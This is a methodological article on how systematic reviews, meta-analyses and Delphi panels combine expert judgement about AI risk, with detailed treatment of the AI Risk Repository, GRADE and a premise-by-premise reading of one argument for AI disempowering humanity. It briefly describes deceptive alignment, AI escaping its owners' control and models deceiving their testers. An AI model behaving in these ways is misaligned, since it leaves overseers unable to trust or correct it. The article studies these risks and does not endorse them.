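# Systematic reviews, meta-analyses and Delphi studies of expert judgement on AI risk

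## Why expert judgement on AI risk is collected and combined

Evidence synthesis means combining many studies or judgements by a stated, repeatable procedure. Most of its methods come from medicine and long-range forecasting, and researchers have since applied them to AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause harm. A systematic review combines documents, a meta-analysis combines numerical results, and a Delphi study combines the judgements of a panel of experts.

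### Risks with outcome data and risks without

Some AI harms are happening now. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, list facial recognition systems that discriminate against women and people of colour, and image generators that people use to make pornography of others without their consent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add privacy violations and deepfake fraud. Investigators can measure harms like these. They can run a face recognition system on photographs of different groups and compare the error rates, or add up what a bank's customers lost to cloned voices. Many victims never report fraud, so the data will be incomplete, but it will eventually expose a badly wrong estimate.

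Researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a catastrophic loss of control. Loss of control here means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The available evidence is indirect: experiments on present systems, incidents in which a system oversteps its limits, theoretical arguments, and comparisons with other technologies. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from this evidence requires a long inference, which experts make very differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates at both ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is effectively zero. A minister who consults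 only one expert will therefore get an answer that depends mostly on which expert it is.

Decision-makers ask for expert judgement because they have to divide limited money and attention among many risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. No dataset provides that likelihood for extinction. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal expert elicitation (a procedure for recording an expert's belief, often as a probability) as one of the only options when policymakers cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Minas and Jorm (2010), in *Where there is no evidence*, argue that people will make health policy decisions whether or not any evidence exists.

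Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could borrow from other safety-critical industries. AGI here means AI that matches or beats humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They strongly recommend the Delphi technique, partly because it focuses on the future and lets people with different viewpoints take part anonymously. They warn that none of the ten techniques will suffice for catastrophic risks, and say companies should also test their models directly for dangerous capabilities.

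### The three methods

A systematic review is a literature review with an explicit question, search, inclusion rules and extraction method. For example, Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos (2025), in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, reviewed how medical societies use expert opinion. They searched a medical database for clinical guidelines, kept 390 of the 965 records they found, and compiled a list of 473 societies from these and other sources. Two reviewers then searched independently for each society's manual on writing guidelines, and the team extracted the same items from each of the 98 manuals they found. A systematic review produces a structured summary, which in medicine usually includes a rating of how far to trust each finding. Papers on AI risk are more often lists of possible harms than reports of trials, so a review of them tends to produce a catalogue, such as the AI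 Risk Repository.

A meta-analysis statistically pools numerical results from several studies of the same quantity, generally giving more weight to larger studies. It produces a single estimate, an interval of uncertainty around it, and a measure of heterogeneity, which is variation between the studies' results beyond what sampling error would produce. The requirement that the studies measure the same quantity is hard to meet. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a manual for rating medical evidence, describes a pooled analysis of surgery to clear a narrowed carotid artery. Results varied widely across all patients. When the analysts split the patients into groups, they found that surgery helped those with symptoms and severe narrowing but not those with moderate narrowing and no symptoms, so a single average would have described neither group.

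A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see the panel's answers and reasons and may revise their own. It produces a distribution of answers, the reasons behind them and often a verdict on whether the panel agrees, based on a numerical rule called the consensus criterion. Saeri and colleagues, who used this method to ask 272 experts about 24 AI risks, give two reasons for using several rounds. Experts can learn from each other's arguments with less pressure from status and conformity, and those who differed only because they had misunderstood a definition can correct themselves.

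The results of one method can also be used in another. Minas and Jorm describe a Delphi study by Alzheimer's Disease International on how common dementia is in countries where nobody had measured it. Twelve experts received a systematic review of the published surveys, along with facts such as mortality in each region. They then estimated prevalence for every world region in five-year age bands from 60 upwards. Their figures implied that 24 million people had dementia in 2001, 60% of them in developing countries.

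### Agreement, accuracy and strength of evidence

Readers of such studies can easily take one of four things for another: agreement among experts, agreement among documents, accuracy, and strength of evidence.

A Delphi study measures agreement among experts directly. Experts may give the same answer because they have seen the same good evidence, or because they trained in the same places and read the same papers. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Agreement is also separate from confidence. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, found that experts' judgements moved closer together while the experts became less sure of them.

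A reviewer can measure agreement among documents by counting how many papers name a risk or reach a conclusion. But authors cite each other, so forty papers may repeat a single argument, and the count reflects attention to a risk at least as much as its danger. Agreement among separate trials can also mislead. Schünemann and colleagues report a meta-analysis of heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, a painkiller, in which the standard statistic for heterogeneity was zero. The investigators then separated the trials by whether an outside committee had judged the outcomes. In trials with a committee, patients on the drug had 3.88 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 8.02). In trials without one, they had 0.79 times the risk (0.29 to 2.13), which looks like no harm. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

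Accuracy is how closely a judgement matches what happens. Probabilities are usually tested for calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. This test requires outcomes, and for extinction no usable outcomes will arrive. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of structured elicitation in natural resource management, concludes that even with good procedure, researchers can never guarantee accurate or well-calibrated judgements in such conditions. It argues for structure because other people can then review and repeat the work, and because the judgements come out as accurate as the circumstances allow.

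Strength of evidence concerns how well the underlying observations support an estimate. Medicine's most developed scheme for rating it comes from the GRADE working group, a collaboration of health researchers and clinicians that began in 2000. Schünemann and colleagues set out its four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate |
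| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

Raters can lower a grade for five reasons, one of which is unexplained inconsistency between studies. The three reasons to raise it are a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and plausible biases that would all have worked against the result. Agreement is not a reason to raise a grade. A panel could therefore be unanimous about a claim that rests on very low quality evidence, and a unanimous panel on AI extinction risk would be in roughly that position.

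### Is an expert's opinion evidence?

Older rankings of medical evidence, such as the one the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination used in 1979, put expert opinion last. GRADE doesn't rank it as a type of evidence at all. Schünemann and colleagues write that an expert who gives an opinion is interpreting some body of evidence, which could be anything from a few patients in the expert's own practice to a set of randomised trials. Readers therefore need to know what evidence the opinion is based on.

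Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), explain the distinction with the example of a surgeon. Her report that she operated on 100 men with prostate cancer and that none of them died of it is evidence, while her claim that the operation works is an opinion, which she may have drawn from those same 100 men. They want guideline panels to collect such observations systematically and leave the conclusions to the whole panel. One guideline group tried this for catastrophic antiphospholipid antibody syndrome, a rare disease, by using a structured form to ask specialists how many patients they had seen and how large an effect various treatments had. The group then appraised the replies as it would a published case series and rated the certainty of this evidence very low.

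None of this removes the need for judgement. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, object to calling some guidelines "evidence-based" and others "consensus-based". Every guideline needs both evidence and consensus, because somebody always has to decide whether a trial's flaws are serious, or whether results in younger patients apply to older ones. Djulbegovic and Guyatt require these judgements to be consistent with the underlying evidence.

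Medical societies disagree about whether expert opinion counts as evidence. The Infectious Diseases Society of America says it is not a level of evidence, while Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists lists it as level 4. Of the 98 manuals that Nagavci and colleagues examined, 65 mention expert opinion. In 47 of those, its role is to fill gaps in the evidence, and in only five is it to interpret existing evidence.

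Minas and Jorm give the fullest reply in defence of structured judgement. They accept that a consensus of experts is weaker than a meta-analysis of trials, but argue that where there are no trials, the alternative is usually one person's experience, and a group generally judges better than an individual. They also argue that a consensus of experts decided to rank trials above opinion in the first place. This second argument shows that judgement is involved everywhere, which GRADE's defenders already say, but it gives no reason to think that judgement can replace observation. Minas and Jorm themselves emphasise the basis for a consensus, and they expect many consensuses to turn out wrong.

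By that test, the AI case is harder than the medical ones. The dementia panel could extrapolate from countries with surveys to countries without them, but a panel on human extinction has no comparable data to start from. AI researchers can still supply evidence in GRADE's sense, such as how many times in a hundred runs a model deceived its testers. But an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction this century is an interpretation of many such observations, combined with a good deal of theory. Panels are still worth asking, because somebody will act on some estimate anyway, and one recorded with reasons is open to challenge. The reasons matter about as much as the estimate, because they are the only part an outsider can check.

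### Three sources of disagreement

Experts who give different answers may be reading the question differently. Field notes that forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined, and his survey defined it as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Saeri and colleagues asked about the welfare of AI systems, but their severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, so they told the panel to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing and were a poor guide to how important they thought the risk was. The same problem occurs outside AI. Experts in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, had different ideas of what counted as a "policy action". Better definitions can remove much of this disagreement,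 and further rounds of a Delphi study are better at resolving it than at resolving other kinds.

Other experts share a definition but differ about the facts. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They averaged 3.57 and 2.40, respectively, on whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. These figures need some caution because only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and safety researchers made up roughly 9% of the sample, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme. Even so, experiments and time could narrow these disagreements.

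Experts who agree on the risks can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Two experts could agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe and a large chance of great benefit, and one would build AGI soon while the other never would. Field offered his respondents choices from "never" to "as fast as possible" and found little consensus, even within professions. This kind of disagreement is considered normal in medicine. Schünemann and colleagues discuss a lung cancer treatment for which high-quality evidence shows that it extends life by a few months but causes more side effects. A panel may give it only a weak recommendation, because patients value those months differently and further trials would not change that.

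In practice the three are hard to separate. Respondents to Field who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who wanted it never averaged 1.8. A one-time survey cannot show whether the factual belief produced the preference or the reverse. A severity scale can also build value judgements into what looks like a forecast. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used puts more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and authoritarian lock-in in the same top category. They concede that these may not be equivalent and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths, a judgement on which experts with identical forecasts could disagree.

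## Systematic reviews of the literature on AI risk

Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up dozens of lists of what could go wrong with AI, and the lists don't match. One author uses "privacy" to mean that a model leaks its training data, while another uses it to mean that a government watches its citizens. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) combined the lists into one database with common categories. They released a first version in 2024 and published the full review in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. The review follows most of the standard steps of a systematic review and documents them closely, so it is the main example here.

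### From protocol to database

A review team first writes its question and rules into a protocol. If the team registers the protocol publicly before searching, readers can later check whether it changed the rules, perhaps because it disliked the results. Slattery and colleagues registered theirs in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and data. They looked for documents whose main purpose was to propose a classification of AI risks that applied across several places and industries. They excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, and documents that were not in English or only discussed someone else's classification.

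The team then wrote a search string, a logical formula that a database matches against titles, abstracts and keywords. It required a term for AI, a term for a classification ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a term for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). The team ran it on 4 April 2024 in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and on seven servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. They then checked the references of every document they had accepted, looked up later work that cited those documents, and asked authors and other experts which documents were missing. These searches produced 17,288 separate records.

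Two people screened titles and abstracts independently, after agreeing on 21 of 23 records in a trial run. They used software that puts the records most likely to be relevant first (the next section covers such tools), so they stopped after 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. They then assessed the full text of 91 documents and included 43.

Only 21 of those 43 documents came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and nine from expert suggestions. The team has kept taking suggestions since then, adding 22 documents by March 2025 and nine more by December 2025. That brought the total to 74, of which experts had suggested 40. Another team could rerun the search and should get much the same records, but it couldn't reproduce the suggestions, which depend on who heard about the project and chose to write in.

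After registering the protocol, Slattery and colleagues added two exclusion rules. They dropped documents about a single category of risk, and documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. They disclosed the change and said it was meant to keep only the most relevant documents. The single-category rule affects one of their headline findings. Only two of the 74 included documents mention the welfare of AI systems, which the team treats as a gap in the literature. But a paper entirely about AI welfare would break the rule. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, is one such paper, and the team cites it but did not include it in the 74. The rule also left room for judgement, as the team accepted a 2025 report on risks from interacting AI agents even though all of its risks fell into a single subdomain of the final scheme.

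Five people then extracted the risks, one person per document, and entered each risk into a spreadsheet with its original wording and page number. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people work on each document would have reduced errors. The team recorded 1,725 entries but far fewer distinct risks, because many documents name the same risks and an entry can be either a broad heading, such as "Privacy risks", or a narrower item beneath it.

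In a medical review the team would now appraise each study. The Repository's published methods go straight from extraction to synthesis.

### Fitting the risks into one scheme

Slattery and colleagues organised the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, reviewers pick a published classification that already suits their purpose and sort their items into it. They look for common themes among the items that don't fit, add or redefine categories to hold them, and sort again until every relevant item has a place. This is quicker than building categories from scratch by comparing all 1,725 entries. The team used the method twice, because some documents classify the causes of AI risks and others classify the harms.

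The team based its classification of causes on a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangerous AI by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The cause could be external (on purpose, by mistake, or from the environment) or internal to the system. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, would count as a deliberate external cause after deployment. Over three rounds, the team turned this taxonomy into three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each question also had an "other" option. Under this scheme, the fake news example is human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination, at 18% of risks.

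Overall, the team attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. It coded each risk as the author presented it, so these figures describe how authors phrase risks. If a hiring tool discriminates, one author will write that the AI makes biased decisions and another that its developers chose poor training data.

To classify harms, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which has six areas of risk from language models. The entries that didn't fit were mostly about the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance among the people building and regulating them. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains, bringing the total to 24 subdomains. The Delphi panel of 272 experts later rated these subdomains. Of the 1,725 entries, 1,506 fit this scheme.

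| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

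The domains still reflect the team's choice of starting point. Weidinger's scheme had no area for AI systems that pursue their own goals, unreliable software, opaque models or AI welfare, so the team had to add a domain that groups them together, and it is now the largest. If the team had started from the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which they coded as covering only three of the seven domains, they would probably have had to add discrimination later instead.

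Misinformation comes last in the table for a similar reason. Each risk gets only one code, and deliberate disinformation is coded under malicious actors, so the misinformation domain covers only falsehoods that spread without anyone intending harm. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale are mentioned in 51% of documents, so misinformation's last place doesn't mean that authors worry least about false information.

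Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether people outside the team would put a new risk in the same category as the team would. They also did not record how likely or severe each risk is. The Repository therefore gives a good picture of what people have written about, and anyone planning a risk assessment could use it to check for omissions, but not to decide which of the 24 subdomains to deal with first.

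### Reviews of systemic and existential risk

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the narrower topic of systemic risk. They took the idea from the European Union's AI Act, where it covers large-scale harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. They tested two search strings on samples from three databases and kept the one that returned a higher share of relevant records (24.8% against 13.4%). The search found 1,781 records, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three people independently screened every title and abstract, a stricter procedure than the Repository's. They checked 112 documents in detail and accepted 86, from which they identified 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk.

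The later steps were much less thorough. Uuk and colleagues read the 86 documents quickly to see which risks each one named, and left careful coding for a later version. They also chose not to judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Their list of sources of risk therefore includes both the energy use of AI, which can be measured, and "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' goals until they deploy it. The list doesn't indicate that the evidence for the two is very different.

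McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed risks from AGI, assuming that somebody would build it. They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 records. Eleven articles passed screening, and their reference lists yielded five more. The small size of this literature was the review's most useful finding. Of the 16 articles, eight were philosophical discussions, five applied a model, two assessed existing standards and legal processes, and one surveyed public perceptions. Only three specified what the AGI would be used for. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six groups, including AGI escaping its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, and existential risks. These groups overlap, since an AGI with unsafe goals escaping control is one of the main ways an existential catastrophe could happen.

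In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine what writers on existential risk take for granted. They searched the academic indexes Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, found 233 records and ended up with 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper in full. They call the result an integrative narrative review, meaning that they interpret and criticise the literature more than they tabulate it.

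Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI in terms of competition with humans and move from present systems to AGI without defining AGI. A good number invoke machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise. Many put numbers on dates and probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money, institutions or politics that AI development depends on. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI capability will run into physical and resource limits.

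Bareis and colleagues' evidence supports their complaint that this literature is often careless, but not their further claim that the futures it describes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. Even if 81 papers argue badly for a danger, that doesn't change how likely the danger is. To show that loss of control is implausible, Bareis and colleagues would have needed to show which premise fails in the best available argument for it.

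*Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is compiling threat models, or accounts of the causal steps by which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. This should be more informative than another list of risks, because two authors who both write "loss of control" may mean quite different mechanisms. The organisations have registered a protocol and asked experts for missing documents. As of May 2026, their project page described a set of candidate documents still awaiting full review and gave no results.

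### Journals, preprints and forums

Much of the debate about catastrophic AI risk takes place outside journals, in reports, preprints, and blog and forum posts. The five reviews have very different rules about this grey literature.

| Review | Accepts | Leaves out | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Journal and conference papers, preprints, reports | Book chapters, theses, commentaries | 74 |
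| Uuk and colleagues | Journal and conference papers, working papers, reports, books, dissertations | Blogs, websites, magazines, newspapers | 86 |
| McLean and colleagues | Peer-reviewed journal articles | Conference papers, preprints, books, other grey literature | 16 |
| Bareis and colleagues | Articles indexed in Scopus or Web of Science | Everything else | 81 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute | Academic work, Alignment Forum posts, other posts with a named author and a stable link | Documents that only cite existing threat models | No results yet |

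The Repository's 74 documents consist of 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, eight conference papers and 15 reports. At most 25 of them would meet McLean's rule. The rule would exclude Weidinger's 2021 paper, the most cited in the collection with 1,106 citations, as well as the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

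McLean and colleagues exclude books from their review, but their introduction relies repeatedly on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the claim that AGI could threaten humanity. Their results therefore cover what journals had published about AGI by 2020 but omit the work that most of the journal authors were responding to.

Bareis and colleagues restricted their review to indexed papers because they expected indexing standards to ensure rigorous scrutiny, including of the quality of argument. But they found bold and unsupported claims throughout those papers, which is good evidence that indexing doesn't filter out poor arguments. They concede that critics of existential-risk claims seem to publish elsewhere. Many proponents do too. *AI 2027*, for example, a scenario forecast published on its authors' own website in 2025, is largely about chips, spending and rivalry between the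 United States and China, the background conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. It appeared after their search, but their rules would have excluded it anyway.

Including forum posts also has drawbacks. Nobody has to review a post before it is published, and the author can change it afterwards. Posts also often lack an abstract or keywords for a search string to match. Most users of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers working on how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, already take catastrophic risk seriously. Searching it without an equivalent source of sceptics would over-represent that view, much as searching only journals over-represents academics. The Existential Risk Observatory and its partners partly address this by inviting posts from other platforms, although the balance will depend on who responds.

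The case for including grey literature seems stronger here than in medicine, because few medical trials are reported only in blog posts, whereas the original version of an AI risk argument may be in one. All four completed reviews accepted only documents in English, so they miss work that exists only in Chinese.

### Rating an argument

A reviewer who includes forum posts and philosophy papers needs a way to judge their quality. Medical reviewers use tools that rate a study's risk of bias. Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews, has a tool for randomised trials that covers five matters: how the trial assigned patients to treatments, whether they stuck to the assigned treatment, whether outcome data are missing, how investigators measured the outcome, and whether they selected which results to report. Flaws in any of these can bias a trial's result. An argument that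 AI systems would seek power has no patients, treatments or outcomes, so none of the five criteria apply to it.

The Joanna Briggs Institute, an Australian organisation that develops methods for evidence reviews, has published a checklist for text and expert opinion. An appraiser answers six questions with yes, no, unclear or not applicable:

1. Is it clear whose opinion this is?
2. Does that person have standing in the field?
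3. Does the opinion centre on the interests of the people it affects?
4. Does it come from a process of analysis, with a logic the reader can follow?
5. Does it refer to existing literature?
6. Does it defend any departure from that literature?

Leonard Dung's 2024 paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one of the 81 that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, makes a good test. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. He has four main premises:

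1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, incentives and failures of coordination mean that somebody will build it.
3. Aligning AI with its designers' goals is hard and many actors may build powerful systems, so some powerful AI will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of goals, so misaligned AI will try to do it.

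The paper does well on the checklist. Dung is named as the author, writes for the benefit of humanity in general, states his premises explicitly, cites the literature and defends each step. The only difficult question is whether he has standing in the field. He is a philosopher who has published on AI misalignment, but his first premise belongs to computer science and his second to economics and politics, and hardly anyone has standing in all these fields. An appraiser would probably still answer yes.

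Thorstad's paper would score about the same as Dung's on the checklist. He is also a philosopher, his reasoning is explicit, and he engages with the literature he rejects. But he doubts the rapid, sustained growth in capability that would make Dung's first premise easy to accept. The checklist can't help a reader choose between them, because none of its questions is about whether a premise is true. It would still help a reviewer screen several hundred forum posts by excluding anonymous or unreasoned assertions.

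A more useful appraisal would take the premises one at a time and rate the evidence for each. This is close to what GRADE recommends when it tells panels to look past an opinion to the evidence underneath. Suppose a reader gives each of Dung's premises a probability, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then the product:

P(all four) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

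A reader who finds each premise 90% likely gets a product of 66%, and one who finds each 80% likely gets 41%. If the second reader decides that the alignment problem is fairly easy and lowers the third premise to 20%, the product falls to 10%. These figures cover only Dung's route to disempowerment, so the total could be higher if there are others. But moderate confidence in each premise justifies a much weaker conclusion than his "will". A reviewer can also use the figures to decide where to look for evidence. In this example the result depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is, and experiments can provide some evidence about that.

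None of the reviews does this, though some have made up their own criteria. Bareis and colleagues list questions for readers to ask about existential-risk claims. Several are good, such as whether the author expects growth in capability to be linear or exponential, whether the argument takes account of economic and material constraints, and whether the author or their organisation gains from drawing attention to AI. The questions about metaphors, imagery and tone are weaker, since someone who writes in an alarmed tone may still be right. Because the questions were written for people who claim that AI poses an existential risk, fewer of them would apply to a sceptic who calmly assumed that progress would stall.

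*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a literature review of scenarios in which people lose control of AI, uses two criteria of its own to decide whether a scenario is "concrete". Concrete scenarios are easier to plan for and to criticise, so concreteness is a reasonable test of whether a scenario is useful. But concrete scenarios are also less probable than vague ones, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

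### What a count of documents measures

These reviews contain no quality ratings or probabilities, so their main numbers are counts of the documents that mention each risk. Slattery and colleagues found that 63% of documents mention unfair discrimination, 49% mention AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and 21% mention competitive dynamics between developers. These percentages don't rank the risks by importance or likelihood.

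The 74 documents can't be read this way because they aren't independent. Three are by Weidinger and colleagues, and the reviewers coded the 2021 and 2022 papers as covering the same six domains and the same number of subdomains. Twelve documents mention unequal performance across groups, meaning that systems work less well for some people than for others. All three Weidinger papers are among the twelve, so a quarter of the apparent support comes from a single line of work. Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Bernd Wirtz are each the first author of two documents.

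Errors occasionally show that authors have copied from one another. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) credits Yampolskiy's 2016 paper with classifying risks by entity, intention and timing. Yampolskiy used timing and cause, and Slattery and colleagues later revised his scheme into the three-part version. Most likely, the description came from the Repository, or from something based on it, and nobody checked the original. Copying is harder to notice when the copied description is correct or the copied risk is plausible.

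Reviews also include other reviews among their sources. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a summary on the project's website, introduces McLean's review as the eighth framework in the database. The 16 articles behind that review thus enter the Repository as one document, while Weidinger's work enters as three. Uuk and colleagues used eight papers to help choose their search terms, and five of them are also in the Repository. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both the Repository and Uuk's review. Both list discrimination and loss of control as major categories, but a policymaker shouldn't treat this as two separate findings because the reviews overlap.

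Counts also depend on which topics researchers are writing about at the time. All five documents that the Repository team coded as covering risks from interacting AI agents date from 2024 or 2025. A count made in 2023 would have been zero, which would not have shown that there was no danger. The share of risks, as opposed to documents, is also distorted by how finely each document divides them. A document that splits toxic content into ten subcategories adds ten entries to the database, instead of the one it would add by mentioning toxic content once.

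Even perfectly independent documents might reveal little about probability. Suppose an author would mention a risk with probability *a* if it were serious and with probability *b* if it weren't. When *n* independent authors mention it, Bayes' rule gives the revised odds that it is serious:

revised odds = prior odds × (a/b)ⁿ

People who write taxonomies usually try to be complete, so they list risks that seem possible whether or not they think them likely. This makes the ratio *a*/*b* close to 1. If it is exactly 1, even forty mentions don't change the odds. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, each independent mention multiplies the odds by 1.2, and ten multiply them by about six. But if nine of the ten authors copied from the first, all ten mentions together multiply the odds by only 1.2.

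Slattery and colleagues mostly avoid treating how often a risk is mentioned as a measure of its importance. They found that 62% of risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, and they say that the right balance between the two depends on evidence about frequency and severity that their review didn't collect. But they also suggest that regulators might use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (their results give 38%) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI systems. A regulator who divided a budget in those proportions would be funding whatever authors had written about most. The counts are more useful for finding omissions. Only two documents covered AI welfare and five covered interacting agents, which is a good reason to ask a panel of experts how likely or serious they think each risk is.

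## Rapid, living and machine-assisted reviews

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average systematic review takes about 67 weeks. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than a year often passes between a review's search and its publication. The gap was about two years for the AI Risk Repository.

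A delay like this does more harm in AI than in most of medicine, where a drug still has the same effect two years after its trial. For example, Harasgama and colleagues searched in February 2025 for studies of AI tools that help with reviews, and more than half of the 222 articles they included dated from 2024. By the time their review came out, developers had released much newer models than the ones in those articles.

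### Shortcuts and what they cost

In a rapid review, reviewers save time by omitting or shortening some steps of a systematic review, and they report which ones. *Paper 2*, a guide to performing such reviews, reports that policymakers will give up some certainty for speed but still expect a rapid review to be nearly as valid as a full one. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) sets a six-month limit and describes which shortcuts are acceptable.

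| Step | What Garritty and colleagues allow |
|---|---|
| Question | A narrow one, with at most seven outcomes |
| Databases | As few as two |
| Dates and languages | Limits, if the team justifies them |
| Grey literature | A limited search, or none if the topic doesn't need it |
| Screening | Two people screen about 20% of records, then one person screens the rest if the two agreed closely |
| Extraction | One person extracts, and a second checks the data that could change the conclusions |
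| Appraisal | One person rates each study's risk of bias, and a second checks |

Some rapid reviews skip appraisal of the included studies, but Garritty and colleagues want teams to keep it. They consider only the GRADE rating of certainty optional when time is short.

"Agreed closely" means a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 or more. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two screeners would reach by chance:

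κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most records are irrelevant, and two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time. The Repository's screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, or 91%. Kappa would be 0.83 if each had accepted about half of the records, but only about 0.5 if each had accepted one in ten.

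Garritty and colleagues label the basis for each of their 24 recommendations for rapid reviews, and 19 rest on expert opinion alone. They say the 20% figure for double screening comes from their own experience.

Single screening cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, which also describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. In that trial, people screening alone missed 13% of relevant studies, compared with 3% for pairs. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from zero to 58%. It also discusses two attempts to find out whether missing these studies changed the reviews' conclusions. One found no change, while the other found substantial changes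 in three cases out of six. Although there is little evidence on this, *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* considers single screening acceptable in a rapid review if the screener is experienced.

In a rapid review of AI risk, relying on the database search alone would probably do more damage than using a single screener. It would have missed about half of the Repository's first 43 documents, far more than a lone screener typically would. Garritty and colleagues allow for topics like this one, where grey literature may matter more than conventional databases.

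### A rapid scan of AI risk mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) took more shortcuts than Cochrane's guidance allows. The researchers wanted a common vocabulary for mitigations, which are actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful. They started from well-known frameworks, followed up the references, looked for other work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. They selected 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including a UK government report, guidance from the American standards institute NIST, a Californian bill and a survey of experts.

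They extracted 831 mitigations and revised their categories three times, until all but 16 of the mitigations had a place.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Board oversight, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reports, documentation |
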